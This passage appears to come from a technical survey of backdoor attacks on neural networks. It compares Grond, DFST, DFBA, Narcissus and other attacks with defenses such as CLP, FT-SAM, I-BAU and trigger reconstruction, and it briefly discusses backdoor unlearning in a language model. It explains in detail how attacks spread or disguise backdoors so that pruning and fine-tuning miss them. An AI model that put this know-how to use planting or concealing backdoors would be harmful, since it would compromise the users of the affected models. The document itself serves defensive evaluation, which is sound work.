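Making a backdoor harder to prune may lower clean accuracy, make the trigger less reliable or require more work from the attacker. The table compares each attack with its nearest simpler counterpart. For the pruning-aware and handcrafted attacks, this is an ordinary poisoned backdoor. For DFST and Grond, it is a network trained with the same trigger but without detoxification or injection, respectively. DFBA and the edit masked by noise can only be compared with a clean network. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, in percent, before any defense.

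| Attack | Network and data | Counterpart | Attack | Extra training or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning-aware | Faces | 97.8 / 100 | 97.4 / 99.8 | Control of training; pruning and retraining |
| Pruning-aware | Traffic signs | 84.9 / 99.1 | 82.0 / 89.9 | Same |
| Adversarial embedding | VGG and DenseNet, two datasets | not tabulated | not tabulated | Control of training; a discriminator and 30 to 1,000 epochs |
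| DFST | ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 / 98.5 | 90.0 / 97.6 | Control of training; about 5 hours for the trigger generator and up to 2.5 for detoxification |
| Grond | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.86 / 98.61 | 93.43 / 98.04 | Control of training; a surrogate network |
| Handcrafted | Four datasets | – / 93–100 | at most 3 points lost / 96–100 | Access to the weights; 50 to 250 images |
| DFBA | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.7 / – | 94.3 / 100 | Access to the weights; no data |
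| Edit masked by noise | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.8 / – | 78.3 / 93.5 | Access to the weights; an optimized trigger |

Each attack's designers measured its figures, except for DFBA, which Tajalli and colleagues retested in October 2026. The figures can be compared within a row but not down a column, because the datasets differ in difficulty and the attackers differ in what they control.

Most of the losses in clean accuracy are small, though the pruning-aware attack of Liu and colleagues loses 2.9 points on traffic signs and the edit masked by noise loses 8.5 on ResNet-18. DFBA reduces accuracy less than the comparison by Xu and colleagues suggested, where its clean accuracy was 88.99%. In the retest, it lost 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on Tiny ImageNet.

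These attacks can take substantially more computing than an ordinary backdoor. Tan and Shokri needed 1,000 epochs to resist pruning, in addition to the 100 for the ordinary backdoored network. Grond's surrogate trains for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, the same number as the backdoored network, which roughly doubles the computing.

Control of training seems harder for an attacker to give up. Xu and colleagues tried to replace Grond's injection with poisoned data alone. Besides poisoning the target class, they put the trigger on some images from the other classes and kept their labels correct, hoping the network would then rely less on prominent channels. The attack worked better with fewer of these added images, reaching up to 90.78% success, but CLP always brought the success rate below 6%.

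### Ten attacks under one protocol

Tajalli and colleagues backdoored models with BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Bpp, Adap-blend, Narcissus, Grond, DFST, DFBA and Adap-patch, a relative of Adap-blend that uses patches as triggers. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) and Imagenette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). ResNet-18 was the main architecture, and they also ran checks on CIFAR-10 with VGG16 and the transformer ViT-Small.

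Two of Grond's four designers, Xu and Picek, also co-wrote this study, so it is not a fully independent test of Grond. However, they had no obvious reason to make their own attack look weak, and its results here are clearly worse than in the original paper. The table gives percentages for ResNet-18, with attacks using the higher of two poisoning rates except where noted.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
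|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no backdoor | 94.7 | 73.3 | 59.2 | 87.7 |
| Clean accuracy, Grond | 94.7 | 74.7 | 59.0 | 87.0 |
| Attack success, BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attack success, DFST | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Attack success, Narcissus | 100 | 70.9 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| Attack success, Grond | 92.9 | 58.7 | 76.3 | 60.2 |
| Attack success, Grond at 0.3% poisoning | 76.6 | 43.5 | 74.3 | 1.8 |

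Grond barely reduces clean accuracy, but its trigger fails about a quarter of the time or more on three of the four datasets. That may be acceptable to an attacker who needs only one successful attempt, but if no defender intervenes, BadNets would be better for an attacker who needs the trigger to work on a particular occasion.

The poisoning rates explain part of the pattern. Grond and Narcissus alter only images of the target class, which makes up 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet. Tajalli and colleagues therefore used rates of 0.7% and 0.4% on those datasets, and 5% on the other two. At a rate of 0.3%, the trigger is still on 60% of the target class in Tiny ImageNet, and attack success hardly changes. On Imagenette and CIFAR-10, the same rate puts the trigger on only about 3% of the class. The attack fails on Imagenette but still works 76.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, which is a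 much larger dataset, so the network sees many more poisoned images.

Grond's lower success is probably due partly to its fainter trigger. On CIFAR-10, Grond changes pixel values by about 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Narcissus changes them by up to 0.188 when the attacker uses the trigger. Tajalli and colleagues did not train Grond without its injection, so it is unclear whether the attempt to spread the backdoor causes the shortfall on the harder datasets.

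Results also depend on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, Grond succeeded 85.0% of the time with VGG16 and 100% with ViT-Small, and both backdoored networks had clean accuracy within 0.3 points of their benign counterparts. ViT-Small is a much weaker classifier, with only 80.6% clean accuracy, but this did not help every attack. WaNet's success rate fell from 98.5% on ResNet-18 to 22.1% on ViT-Small, and Bpp's fell from 99.8% to 3.5%.

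### A score that combines reaction and amplification

The study by Tajalli and colleagues is mainly about footprints, their term for the measurable traces a backdoor leaves in the image, the latent representation and the network's channels. No attack had the smallest footprint in all three. Bpp changed the image least, Adap-patch caused the least separation between triggered and clean representations, and Grond left the smallest traces in the channels.

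For the channels, they used TAC, which measures how much the trigger changes a channel's output, and UCLC, the bound on how strongly a channel can amplify a change in its input. They reported the largest UCLC in the whole network and the largest TAC in the last convolutional layer. Either can mislead. A channel with a high UCLC may have nothing to do with the trigger, and a channel with a high TAC may have little effect on the output. They therefore added a third measure, the TAC–UCLC product (TUP):

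$$\mathrm{TUP}_j=\frac{\mathrm{TAC}_j^{bkd}}{\mathrm{TAC}_j^{ben}}\cdot\mathrm{UCLC}_j$$

The numerator is channel $j$'s TAC in the backdoored network, and the denominator is its TAC in a benign network trained on the same dataset. Suppose the trigger changes a channel's output by 6 in the backdoored network and by 2 in the benign one, and the channel's UCLC is 1.5. The ratio is 3, so the channel's TUP is $3\times1.5=4.5$. If a stronger trigger doubled both changes, the ratio would still be 3, so a large change to the image does not by itself raise the score. Tajalli and colleagues average TUP over all channels of the last convolutional layer.

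UCLC is presented as an estimate of a channel's influence on later layers, but the bound contains only the channel's own incoming weights and those of earlier layers. A backdoor channel with a small output and large outgoing weights, like those in Tan and Shokri's targeted attack, could therefore have a low TUP and still control the result. The ratio also assumes that channel $j$ plays a similar role in both networks, which is not guaranteed when the networks are trained separately.

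The denominator matters especially for Grond and Narcissus. Both optimize the trigger to resemble the target class, so the trigger should increase activations even in a benign network. That raises the denominator and lowers TUP, regardless of how many channels the backdoor uses.

### Grond's values and their competitors

The table gives the three measures for ResNet-18 at the higher poisoning rates, with an extra row for Narcissus at 0.3%. The values can be compared only within a dataset, because the scale of activations differs between datasets.

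| Attack | CIFAR-10 UCLC | CIFAR-10 TAC | CIFAR-10 TUP | Tiny ImageNet UCLC | Tiny ImageNet TAC | Tiny ImageNet TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 6.09 | – | – | 4.19 | – | – |
| BadNets | 6.59 | 3.90 | 16.2 | 4.52 | 21.34 | 10.23 |
| Blend | 6.49 | 3.05 | 3.68 | 4.54 | 23.87 | 3.89 |
| DFST | 6.16 | 6.41 | 3.70 | 4.35 | 26.05 | 3.06 |
| Narcissus | 7.37 | 6.23 | 2.15 | 4.28 | 35.86 | 3.19 |
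| Narcissus, 0.3% | 6.88 | 2.15 | 2.13 | 4.33 | 27.24 | 3.25 |
| Grond | 3.60 | 2.43 | 1.87 | 4.33 | 21.89 | 3.24 |
| DFBA | 17.8 | 413 | 10.2 | 21.17 | 959.33 | 3.92 |

On CIFAR-10, Grond has low values on all three measures. Its UCLC and TUP stayed low when Tajalli and colleagues trained it 14 more times, with three different target classes. Over all 15 runs, attack success was at least 80%, UCLC ranged from 3.44 to 4.60, and TUP ranged from 1.68 to 1.87. Among 28 networks infected with BadNets, Blend, WaNet or Bpp, the lowest UCLC was 6.04 and the lowest TUP was 3.61. Grond's TAC, however, overlapped with that of the other networks.

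The low UCLC confirms that Grond's injection works as designed, but it is weak evidence of spreading, because the attacker overwrites channels with a high UCLC after every epoch. TAC and TUP provide a better test, but Narcissus can do about as well as Grond on them, even though it only poisons data and has no step that spreads the backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.3% on CIFAR-10, its TAC is lower than Grond's, its TUP is only slightly higher, and its trigger works 98.9% of the time. At 5%, its TAC is much higher, but its TUP hardly changes. The 28 comparison networks did not include Narcissus.

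The optimized triggers that both attacks use may explain the low TUP better than the injection does. One way to test this is to train a model with Grond's trigger but without the injection, then measure TAC and TUP again.

On Tiny ImageNet, Grond's advantage disappears. Its TAC is about the same as that of BadNets, the simplest attack in the study, and its TUP is slightly above those of DFST and Narcissus. Its UCLC is no lower than a benign network's. Either the injection had little effect on this dataset or the measures did not detect its effect. In both cases, Grond's resemblance to a clean network on CIFAR-10 does not establish that it spreads its backdoor on other data.

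Small differences between attacks mean little. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks with five random seeds, UCLC and TAC typically varied by about 17%, and TUP by about 7%. The ranking of the attacks by UCLC under one seed had essentially no relation to the ranking under another, with an average rank correlation of −0.07, while the ranking by TUP never changed. UCLC and TAC also measure different things, as their rank correlation of only 0.05 across all the ResNet-18 results shows.

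### A weak backdoor also leaves little trace

If a network has not learned the trigger, it processes an image with the trigger almost like the clean original. Activations barely change and no channel stands out, so an attack that has mostly failed looks like a well-hidden backdoor.

TAC and TUP can be low because the backdoor failed. At a poisoning rate of 5%, Bpp on Imagenette succeeded 73.6% of the time and had a TAC of 59.2. At 0.3%, it succeeded 1.0% of the time and had a TAC of 0.394. Grond's lowest TUP, 1.05, comes from the Imagenette network in which its trigger worked only 1.8% of the time. TUP was also lower when the backdoor partly failed. In the five WaNet runs with different seeds, it was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two with the weaker backdoors and between 8.9 and 9.6 in the other three.

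Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison without the weaker attacks. Of the 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate on ResNet-18, 61 reached 60% success and 51 reached 80%. Grond still had the smallest overall footprint in the channels, but only five of its eight combinations reached 60% and only one reached 80%. With the 60% threshold, Narcissus overtook Grond on TUP. The 14 additional Grond runs show that the surviving CIFAR-10 result is repeatable.

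Among the attacks that worked, combinations with nearly 100% success generally left larger traces in the channels than Grond's two combinations on CIFAR-10, which succeeded 76.6% and 92.9% of the time. A faint trigger could explain both Grond's smaller traces and its lower success, so this trade-off does not by itself show that spreading the backdoor makes an attack less successful.

### Unusual smoothness as a possible clue

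Grond's UCLC is lower than the benign network's on three of the four datasets: 3.60 against 6.09 on CIFAR-10, 3.78 against 4.92 on CIFAR-100, and 3.14 against 5.31 on Imagenette. Ordinary training leaves some channels with high amplification even without a backdoor. Grond's rule overwrites any channel above the cutoff, whether or not it is related to the trigger, so the finished network can have a lower UCLC than a benign one.

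This might reveal the attack. CLP looks for channels whose amplification is too high for their layer. A defender could also check whether the network's largest value is too low for its architecture and dataset, using only the weights and some honestly trained networks for comparison. On CIFAR-10, this check would have separated all 15 Grond networks from the benign one and the 28 with ordinary backdoors.

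Tajalli and colleagues did not test such a detector, and it would have limits. They report the UCLC of only one benign ResNet-18 per dataset, and UCLC varies considerably between runs. Several ordinary backdoors also fall below the benign value on CIFAR-100, and Grond does not fall below it on Tiny ImageNet. Honest developers sometimes limit amplification to make a network more stable, so the detector would falsely flag some of their networks. An attacker who knew about the test could loosen the cutoff until the network looked normal, though this would let the backdoor channels stand out more.

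### Do small footprints predict survival?

If these measures capture something a defender can use, attacks with smaller footprints should survive the matching defenses more often. Tajalli and colleagues checked this with ten defenses on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette:

- Neural Cleanse, TABOR and BAN, which try to reconstruct a trigger.
- SPECTRE, spectral signatures, STRIP and BTI-DBF, which they used to detect poisoned samples.
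- CLP, FeatureRE and I-BAU, which they used to repair the network.

Comparing the footprints directly with the defense results would be misleading, because an attack that works only half the time before a defense will tend to have low success afterwards. The study therefore used regression to remove the effects of the dataset and the original attack success from both, then computed rank correlations between what remained.

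The strongest associations were generally between a measure and the defenses that rely on what it measures. Measures of change in the image were most closely associated with the results of trigger reconstruction, measures of separation in the latent representation with those of sample detection, and channel measures with those of network repair. No measure predicted the results of all ten defenses. Tajalli and colleagues conclude that defenses can exploit particular footprints, but that an attack that survives a defense may still have left some.

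This is reasonable support for using the channel measures, but it is little evidence about spreading. CLP is the only method of the ten that selects channels to prune, and it selects them by UCLC, so some association with UCLC is built in. The test omits ABS, which stimulates neurons individually, as well as ANP, RNP and fine-pruning. Its ten attacks also differ in many ways at once. Narcissus and BadNets, for example, differ in their labels and in the strength and shape of their triggers, as well as in their channels.

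### Why a low maximum does not count neurons

Tajalli and colleagues report TAC and UCLC as maxima, which don't show how many channels a backdoor uses. The maximum TAC is the same whether a backdoor changes five channels or 400 by 3 units each. If the total change were known, the maximum would set a lower limit on the number of channels. With a maximum of 3, a total of 300 requires at least 100 channels, and a total of 15 requires at least five. But a fainter trigger or larger outgoing weights can reduce the total without involving more channels.

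TUP has the opposite problem. It is an average, so it can hide a concentrated backdoor. A layer whose 512 channels all score 10 has the same average as a layer where one channel scores 5,120 and the rest score zero. DFBA uses one neuron per layer and has by far the highest UCLC and TAC, yet on CIFAR-10 its TUP of 10.2 is lower than BadNets' 16.2. Tajalli and colleagues point out this limitation and also plot TUP for individual channels, which is more informative than the average.

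A better summary would estimate how many channels share the reaction. If $t_k$ is the TAC of channel $k$, one standard formula is

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_k t_k\right)^2}{\sum_k t_k^2}$$

which equals 1 when one channel does all the reacting and 512 when 512 channels react equally. Even this would count neurons that react to the trigger, including those that change only because an earlier neuron has already detected it. It would not show how many the backdoor needs.

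The choice of layer also limits the evidence. TAC and TUP cover only the last convolutional layer, so both could miss a compact trigger detector nearer the input. UCLC covers the convolutional layers, but a set of weights can be unremarkable and still carry a trigger. Tajalli and colleagues report no channel measures for transformers, so Grond's 100% success on ViT-Small is no evidence that its backdoor is spread out in that model.

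As another kind of evidence, Xu and colleagues recorded how much the weights of 512 neurons changed under FT-SAM, the fine-tuning method that evens out large weights. In the BadNets network, a few neurons changed far more than the rest, whereas in the Grond network the changes were smaller and more even. But FT-SAM left most of Grond's backdoor working, so the weights it changed may not be the ones the backdoor depends on.

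Their pruning test with the true trigger comes closer to counting neurons, but they report the results by TAC cutoff rather than by the number of neurons removed.

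## Which defenses still work

Pruning either keeps or removes a whole neuron. If a backdoor is spread evenly across a hundred neurons that also carry useful features, pruning enough of them to remove the backdoor ruins the classifier. Further training adjusts the weights within each neuron, so it can weaken the neuron's response to the trigger while leaving its other responses mostly unchanged.

Suppose a neuron computes $w\cdot x$ from its input $x$, and the trigger adds the same vector $v$ to every input. The trigger then changes the neuron's value by $w\cdot v$. A defender who knew $v$ could replace the weights with

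$$w'=w-\frac{w\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

so that $w'\cdot v=0$. With $w=(2,1)$ and $v=(0,3)$, the new weights are $(2,0)$. The trigger used to add 3 and now adds nothing, while the neuron's value for the clean input $(5,0.1)$ falls only from 10.1 to 10. The defender could do this in all hundred channels at once. It works less well if clean images also vary a lot in the direction $v$, as they would if the trigger resembles the target class.

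The defender doesn't know $v$, and clean images reveal little about it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a network infected with Blend for 100 epochs on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images. Attack success fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The network already classified those images well, so the gradients were small, and they were no larger for neurons with a high TAC than for the rest. Eggen and colleagues write that fine-tuning trivially succeeds after enough epochs because it eventually amounts to retraining, but this may take far more epochs than a defender would normally run.

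Across the 12 older attacks, average attack success is the same after pruning as after fine-tuning, about 29%, though it is only 5% with FT-SAM. Xu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning methods do better than pruning in their comparison because they can update every neuron. But being able to change every weight is evidently not enough, and a method also needs some way to direct the changes toward the backdoor.

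### FT-SAM: disturbing the large weights

FT-SAM, the method of Zhu and colleagues, combines fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimization, a training technique that favors flat regions. The defender solves

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(w+\epsilon)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on clean images, $\epsilon$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. The diagonal matrix $T_w$ holds the absolute values of the weights, so larger weights may change more. For each batch of clean images, the defender takes four steps:

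1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the error at the current weights.
2. Move the weights by $\epsilon=\rho\,T_w^2g/\lVert T_wg\rVert_2$, which is approximately the most harmful change allowed.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

The factor $T_w^2$ makes the disturbance grow with the square of the weight. If two weights have the same gradient and one is ten times as large, the larger one moves a hundred times as far. The disturbed network makes mistakes on images it used to classify well, which produces the larger gradients that plain fine-tuning lacks. In the Blend network, these gradients were also larger for neurons with a higher TAC.

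FT-SAM, using 5% of the training data, lowered the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 95.71% to 2.47%. Plain fine-tuning lowered it to 38.81%. FT-SAM depends on backdoor neurons having unusually large weights, so a backdoor spread over channels with ordinary weights can survive it, as the Grond attack's backdoors mostly did. But Xu and colleagues gave FT-SAM only 1% of the training data, so a defender with more clean images might do somewhat better.

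### I-BAU: training against a harmful pattern

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, search for a pattern that harms the network and train the network to withstand it. Their method, I-BAU, solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\ H(\delta,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

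where $\theta$ holds the network's weights, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are clean images and their correct labels, and $C$ limits the size of the pattern $\delta$. The same $\delta$ has to work on all the images, as a trigger does. The search raises the error on the correct labels and does not aim for any particular class, so the defender needn't know the target and can face several targets at once.

In each round, the defender starts with $\delta=0$, improves it for a few steps, and then updates the weights. Zeng and colleagues first tried simply alternating between the two, and attack success varied widely across 20 runs. One problem is that a few steps don't find the worst pattern, and the pattern also changes as the weights change. I-BAU accounts for this with the gradient

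$$\nabla_\theta H+\big(\nabla_\theta\delta\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H$$

The first term is the effect of the weights on the error with the pattern held fixed. The second adds the effect of the weights on the pattern. Calculating the second term exactly would take too much computation, so I-BAU approximates it with an iterative solver.

Zeng and colleagues report that 100 clean images can be enough for I-BAU. Since I-BAU never ranks neurons, spreading the backdoor over more of them gives no direct protection against it. I-BAU can fail when a network has many harmful patterns, because its search may find others and leave the trigger untouched. Grond kept a 93.92% success rate against I-BAU, even though its trigger is a small fixed pattern, exactly the kind I-BAU searches for. The search probably found other patterns instead, but Xu and colleagues do not report which ones it found.

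### Feature-shift tuning: moving what the last layer reads

Over four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the frozen random final layer of Min and colleagues lowered average attack success to 15.11%, compared with 74.36% after plain fine-tuning. But it cost about 3 points of clean accuracy, since the rest of the network had to adapt to that layer. Feature-shift tuning also starts from a random final layer but trains it along with the rest, using

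$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \mathcal{L}(\phi,w)+\alpha\langle w,w^{ori}\rangle\qquad\text{with}\quad\lVert w\rVert_2=\lVert w^{ori}\rVert_2$$

where $w$ holds the weights of the final layer, $w^{ori}$ their original values and $\phi$ the weights of all earlier layers. The inner product $\langle w,w^{ori}\rangle$ is large when the two sets of weights point the same way, so the penalty pushes the final layer away from its old solution. If "bird" originally had weights $(3,0)$ on two features, the penalty favors $(-3,0)$. The earlier layers then have to change their output for birds so that birds still score well. Without the condition on the size of $w$, training could lower the penalty endlessly just by making the weights larger.

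In feature-shift tuning, training on clean bird images shifts the model's features for "bird", the backdoor's target class. The trigger's features don't shift with them, so the trigger no longer leads to "bird". The method takes ten epochs and worked with as few as 50 clean images. It should fail if the trigger activates the same features as real birds, because those features move together. Whether it fails depends on this overlap, not on the number of neurons. Grond's trigger has that overlap by design, and the attack succeeded 99.92% of the time after feature-shift tuning.

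### Reconstructing a trigger and unlearning it

Neural Cleanse can use its reconstructed patch for retraining as well as pruning. The defender adds the patch to clean images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the network until the patch no longer affects its predictions. Wang and colleagues used 10% of the training data for this. BTI-DBF replaces the patch search with a generator that can alter each image differently. The defender trains the generator to change the features tied to the backdoor as much as possible and the ordinary ones as little as possible, then fine-tunes the network on the generator's output. The Grond comparison used 5% of the training data for this.

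Zeng and colleagues treat searching for the trigger and then retraining the model as a special case of their own formulation, in which the defender solves the two steps separately. The main risk is that the defender trains the model to ignore the wrong pattern. This is more likely when the trigger works through many ordinary features, because the search can find other patterns that exploit the same features. The Grond attack still succeeded 99.00% of the time after the BTI-DBF defense.

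A defense's success also depends on its training objective. Some defenders use gradient ascent, which raises the error for the target label on triggered inputs but doesn't necessarily restore the correct label. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Shift the Trigger* that this can move the trigger's effect to other classes instead of removing it. The measured attack success rate would then be low, because it counts only the original target class, but triggered inputs would still get wrong labels. They propose a penalty that adjusts during training and stops the ascent from going too far.

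In language models, the defender may not need to find the exact trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore one known backdoor also weakened others. The effect grew quickly with exposure to the known trigger during removal. A defender could therefore plant a backdoor and then remove it, hoping to remove the attacker's as well. Whether this would work on an image classifier with a backdoor spread across many neurons is an open question.

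### Defenses published since Grond

Results for Grond, or for any other network trained with adversarial backdoor injection, are hard to find in papers on newer defenses. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) covers ten attacks and *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve, but neither includes Grond. The most relevant evidence is therefore about mechanisms and about DFST.

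Yang and colleagues first damage the network to identify the target class $c$, as in RNP. They then retrain on clean images of the other classes with the penalty

$$\max\Big(0,\ z_c-\max_{j\ne c}z_j+3\Big)$$

where $z_j$ is the network's score for class $j$. The penalty disappears only when the target class trails the best other class by at least 3. A trigger that used to push an image just over the boundary now falls short. Finally, they prune the inputs to the last layer whose weights for the target class changed most, and fine-tune briefly to restore accuracy on that class.

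With 1% clean data on CIFAR-10, this method cut DFST's attack success from 100% to 0.70% and clean accuracy from 96.56% to 94.57%. I-BAU left DFST's attack success at 24.16%, and fine-pruning left it at 100%. The method might transfer to Grond because it works on the scores rather than on individual hidden neurons, but a trigger that raises the target's score by much more than 3 could still succeed. DFST is also a poor proxy for a spread backdoor, since CLP already removes it.

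Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, cite Grond among the attacks that a supply-chain attacker could use. Instead of looking for backdoor neurons throughout the network, they estimate the trigger's combined effect in the last hidden layer. For each class $k$, they find the smallest vector $s$ that would move every clean image into that class:

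$$\min_{s}\ \tfrac12\lVert s\rVert_2^2\quad\text{with}\quad(w_k-w_j)^{\top}(s+\hat x_i)\ge0\ \text{ for all } j\ne k \text{ and all } i$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the latent representation of clean image $i$, and $w_j$ holds the final layer's weights for class $j$. Only the image furthest from satisfying each condition matters, so ten classes give nine conditions regardless of the number of images. A standard solver can find the exact minimum, which avoids the unreliable search of pixel-based methods. The class with an abnormally short $s$ is the suspected target. The defender then fine-tunes the network to give clean images their correct labels even when $s$ is added to their representations.

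This approach is promising against a backdoor spread over many earlier neurons, because their effects add up in the last hidden layer however many there are. In a ResNet-18 backdoored with an ordinary attack, the estimate $s$ closely matched the true TAC values. The assumption most likely to fail is that the target class stands out. If the target class is "bird" and the trigger uses the same features as real birds, the smallest change that makes the network predict "bird" may be no smaller than the changes needed for other classes. Training the network to ignore changes in that direction could also make it worse at recognizing birds.

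### A twin that was never poisoned

Papers on defenses usually report how much clean accuracy the backdoored network loses. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, point out that this figure mixes the cost of removing a backdoor with what the defense does to any network. To separate them, they train a twin with the same architecture, settings and random seed but without the poisoned data, and run the same defense on it. They call the twin's loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container that one subtracts on a scale. (The benchmark they used, BackdoorBench, does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins had up to ten poisoned images. They excluded twins in which the trigger worked 5% of the time or more.)

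The table gives the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points for BadNets on CIFAR-10, averaged over eleven runs.

| Defense | Backdoored network | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Neural attention distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

Fine-pruning lowers a clean network's accuracy by about a point. It appears to improve the accuracy of backdoored networks slightly because they started about 2 points below their clean counterparts, so there was some lost accuracy to recover. Similarly, the average gain of 0.86 points that Zhu and colleagues report for FT-SAM comes entirely from two attacks that had left the networks at about 84.5% accuracy.

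The twin's loss matters most to someone who applies a defense to every downloaded model as a precaution. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, the average loss, calculated from the table, is 5.68 points for I-BAU and 0.14 for plain fine-tuning.

Xu, Xu and Zhu also show how much removal depends on information that a defender lacks. In BackdoorBench, ANP eliminated BadNets, the simplest attack, in all eleven runs, but the benchmark set the pruning threshold using attack success on the test set. Xu, Xu and Zhu instead capped the loss of clean accuracy at two points. ANP then brought attack success to 5% or less in only 3 of 14 networks, and mean attack success was still 51%. Pruning a fixed 20% of the neurons removed the backdoor from 5 of 8 networks, but it lowered clean accuracy by 7.7 points and destroyed two networks. The networks in these experiments differ from BackdoorBench's in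 architecture and poisoning rate, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

Fine-tuning was just as sensitive to its settings. On the same 14 networks, it removed the backdoor from none with a learning rate of 0.01, one with 0.02 and all 14 with 0.05. A defense that removes BadNets may not remove other attacks. In the BackdoorBench runs, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation removed BadNets every time, but succeeded in only 1 of 69 attempts against four other attacks.

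Neural Cleanse flagged 16 of the 50 clean twins as backdoored, a false-alarm rate of 32%. It flagged at most 5 of 20 Grond networks (25%), so those detections are probably no better than chance, although the two experiments used different setups.

Results also differ widely between laboratories. After plain fine-tuning, Narcissus had a success rate of 92.91% in the comparison by Xu and colleagues but 14.11% in *NT-ML* (2025), where fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by almost 8 points. The two results for ANP are closer, at 49.18% and 53.73%.

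### Attackers who know the defense

Most of these tests use attacks designed before the defense existed. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and changes the attack to get around it, as Grond does with CLP. *SoK*, the 2025 review, covers 183 papers on defenses and finds that about 58% consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Its introduction describes such tests as almost nonexistent, which is too pessimistic given that count. However, the count does not distinguish serious attempts from token ones.

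The review recommends testing every defense against both an adaptive attacker and simple attacks, because a defense that handles hard cases can still fail on easy ones. For example, one clustering defense left BadNets with a 93.8% attack success rate on CIFAR-100. The review also recommends choosing attacks that hide in different places, including the weights, instead of many that hide in the same place. Only 9 of the 183 papers measured how well the attacks were hidden. The review's own experiments use BadNets, Blend, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus, none of which is designed to hide in the weights.

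Those experiments, more than 3,000 in all, raise doubts about defenses that update the whole network. On CIFAR-100 networks with no backdoor, I-BAU left average clean accuracy at 39.6%, compared with 68.3% for neural attention distillation. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet-1K, both methods reduced clean accuracy to nearly zero. The reviewers kept each defense's default settings, and some defenses would probably do better with careful tuning. But a defender facing an unknown backdoor can't measure the attack success rate to guide that tuning.

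*TrojanZoo* (2022), an earlier benchmark, found that most defenses fail against adaptive attacks, but that complementary defenses work better together. An attacker who evades one defense may make the backdoor easier for another to detect or remove, and evading several at once is harder. The benefit of combining defenses may be limited, though, because a single rule about weights helped Grond against defenses as different as CLP, ANP and FT-SAM. Xu and colleagues tested these defenses separately, so it is unknown how Grond would perform against a combination.

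### What a defender can do

A defender who has only the model can run CLP, which needs no images, or compare the network's channel bounds with those of honestly trained networks. Neither is reliable against a careful attacker, and without images the defender can't measure how much the pruning reduced accuracy. Collecting a few dozen labeled images would probably help more than further analysis of the weights. Shrinking the model is not a substitute for a defense, because making it sparse activates the backdoor in *Silent Until Sparse* (2025).

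FT-SAM is a reasonable first choice for a defender who has some clean data, given its low average across the older attacks. The defender should set aside part of the data to measure accuracy, try higher learning rates until accuracy starts to suffer, and add a method that works differently, such as I-BAU. Having more data reduces the loss of accuracy. In the experiments of Xu, Xu and Zhu, fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor by 3.79 points with 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. The Grond results show that none of these steps guarantees removal. If the stakes are high and the model's origin is doubtful, training a new model is safer.

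Defenders do best when they control training, because the attacker can then only poison data and cannot overwrite channels after each epoch. Without the overwriting, CLP defeated Grond's trigger on one network and FT-SAM defeated it on another, so the defender would need both. AdvDoor survived both on ImageNet, so cleaning the data is also important.

Cleaning the training data also has limits. In *SoK*, the data-screening method Meta-Sift was the only defense that worked on ImageNet-1K, with attack success of at most 1% and clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, it stopped Narcissus only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method that starts with examples the defender has verified and cleans the rest based on their similarity to those examples. On CIFAR-10, it lowered Narcissus's success rate to 13.1% and reduced clean accuracy by 2.4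 points, but three other attacks with correct labels still succeeded between 27.2% and 46.2% of the time.
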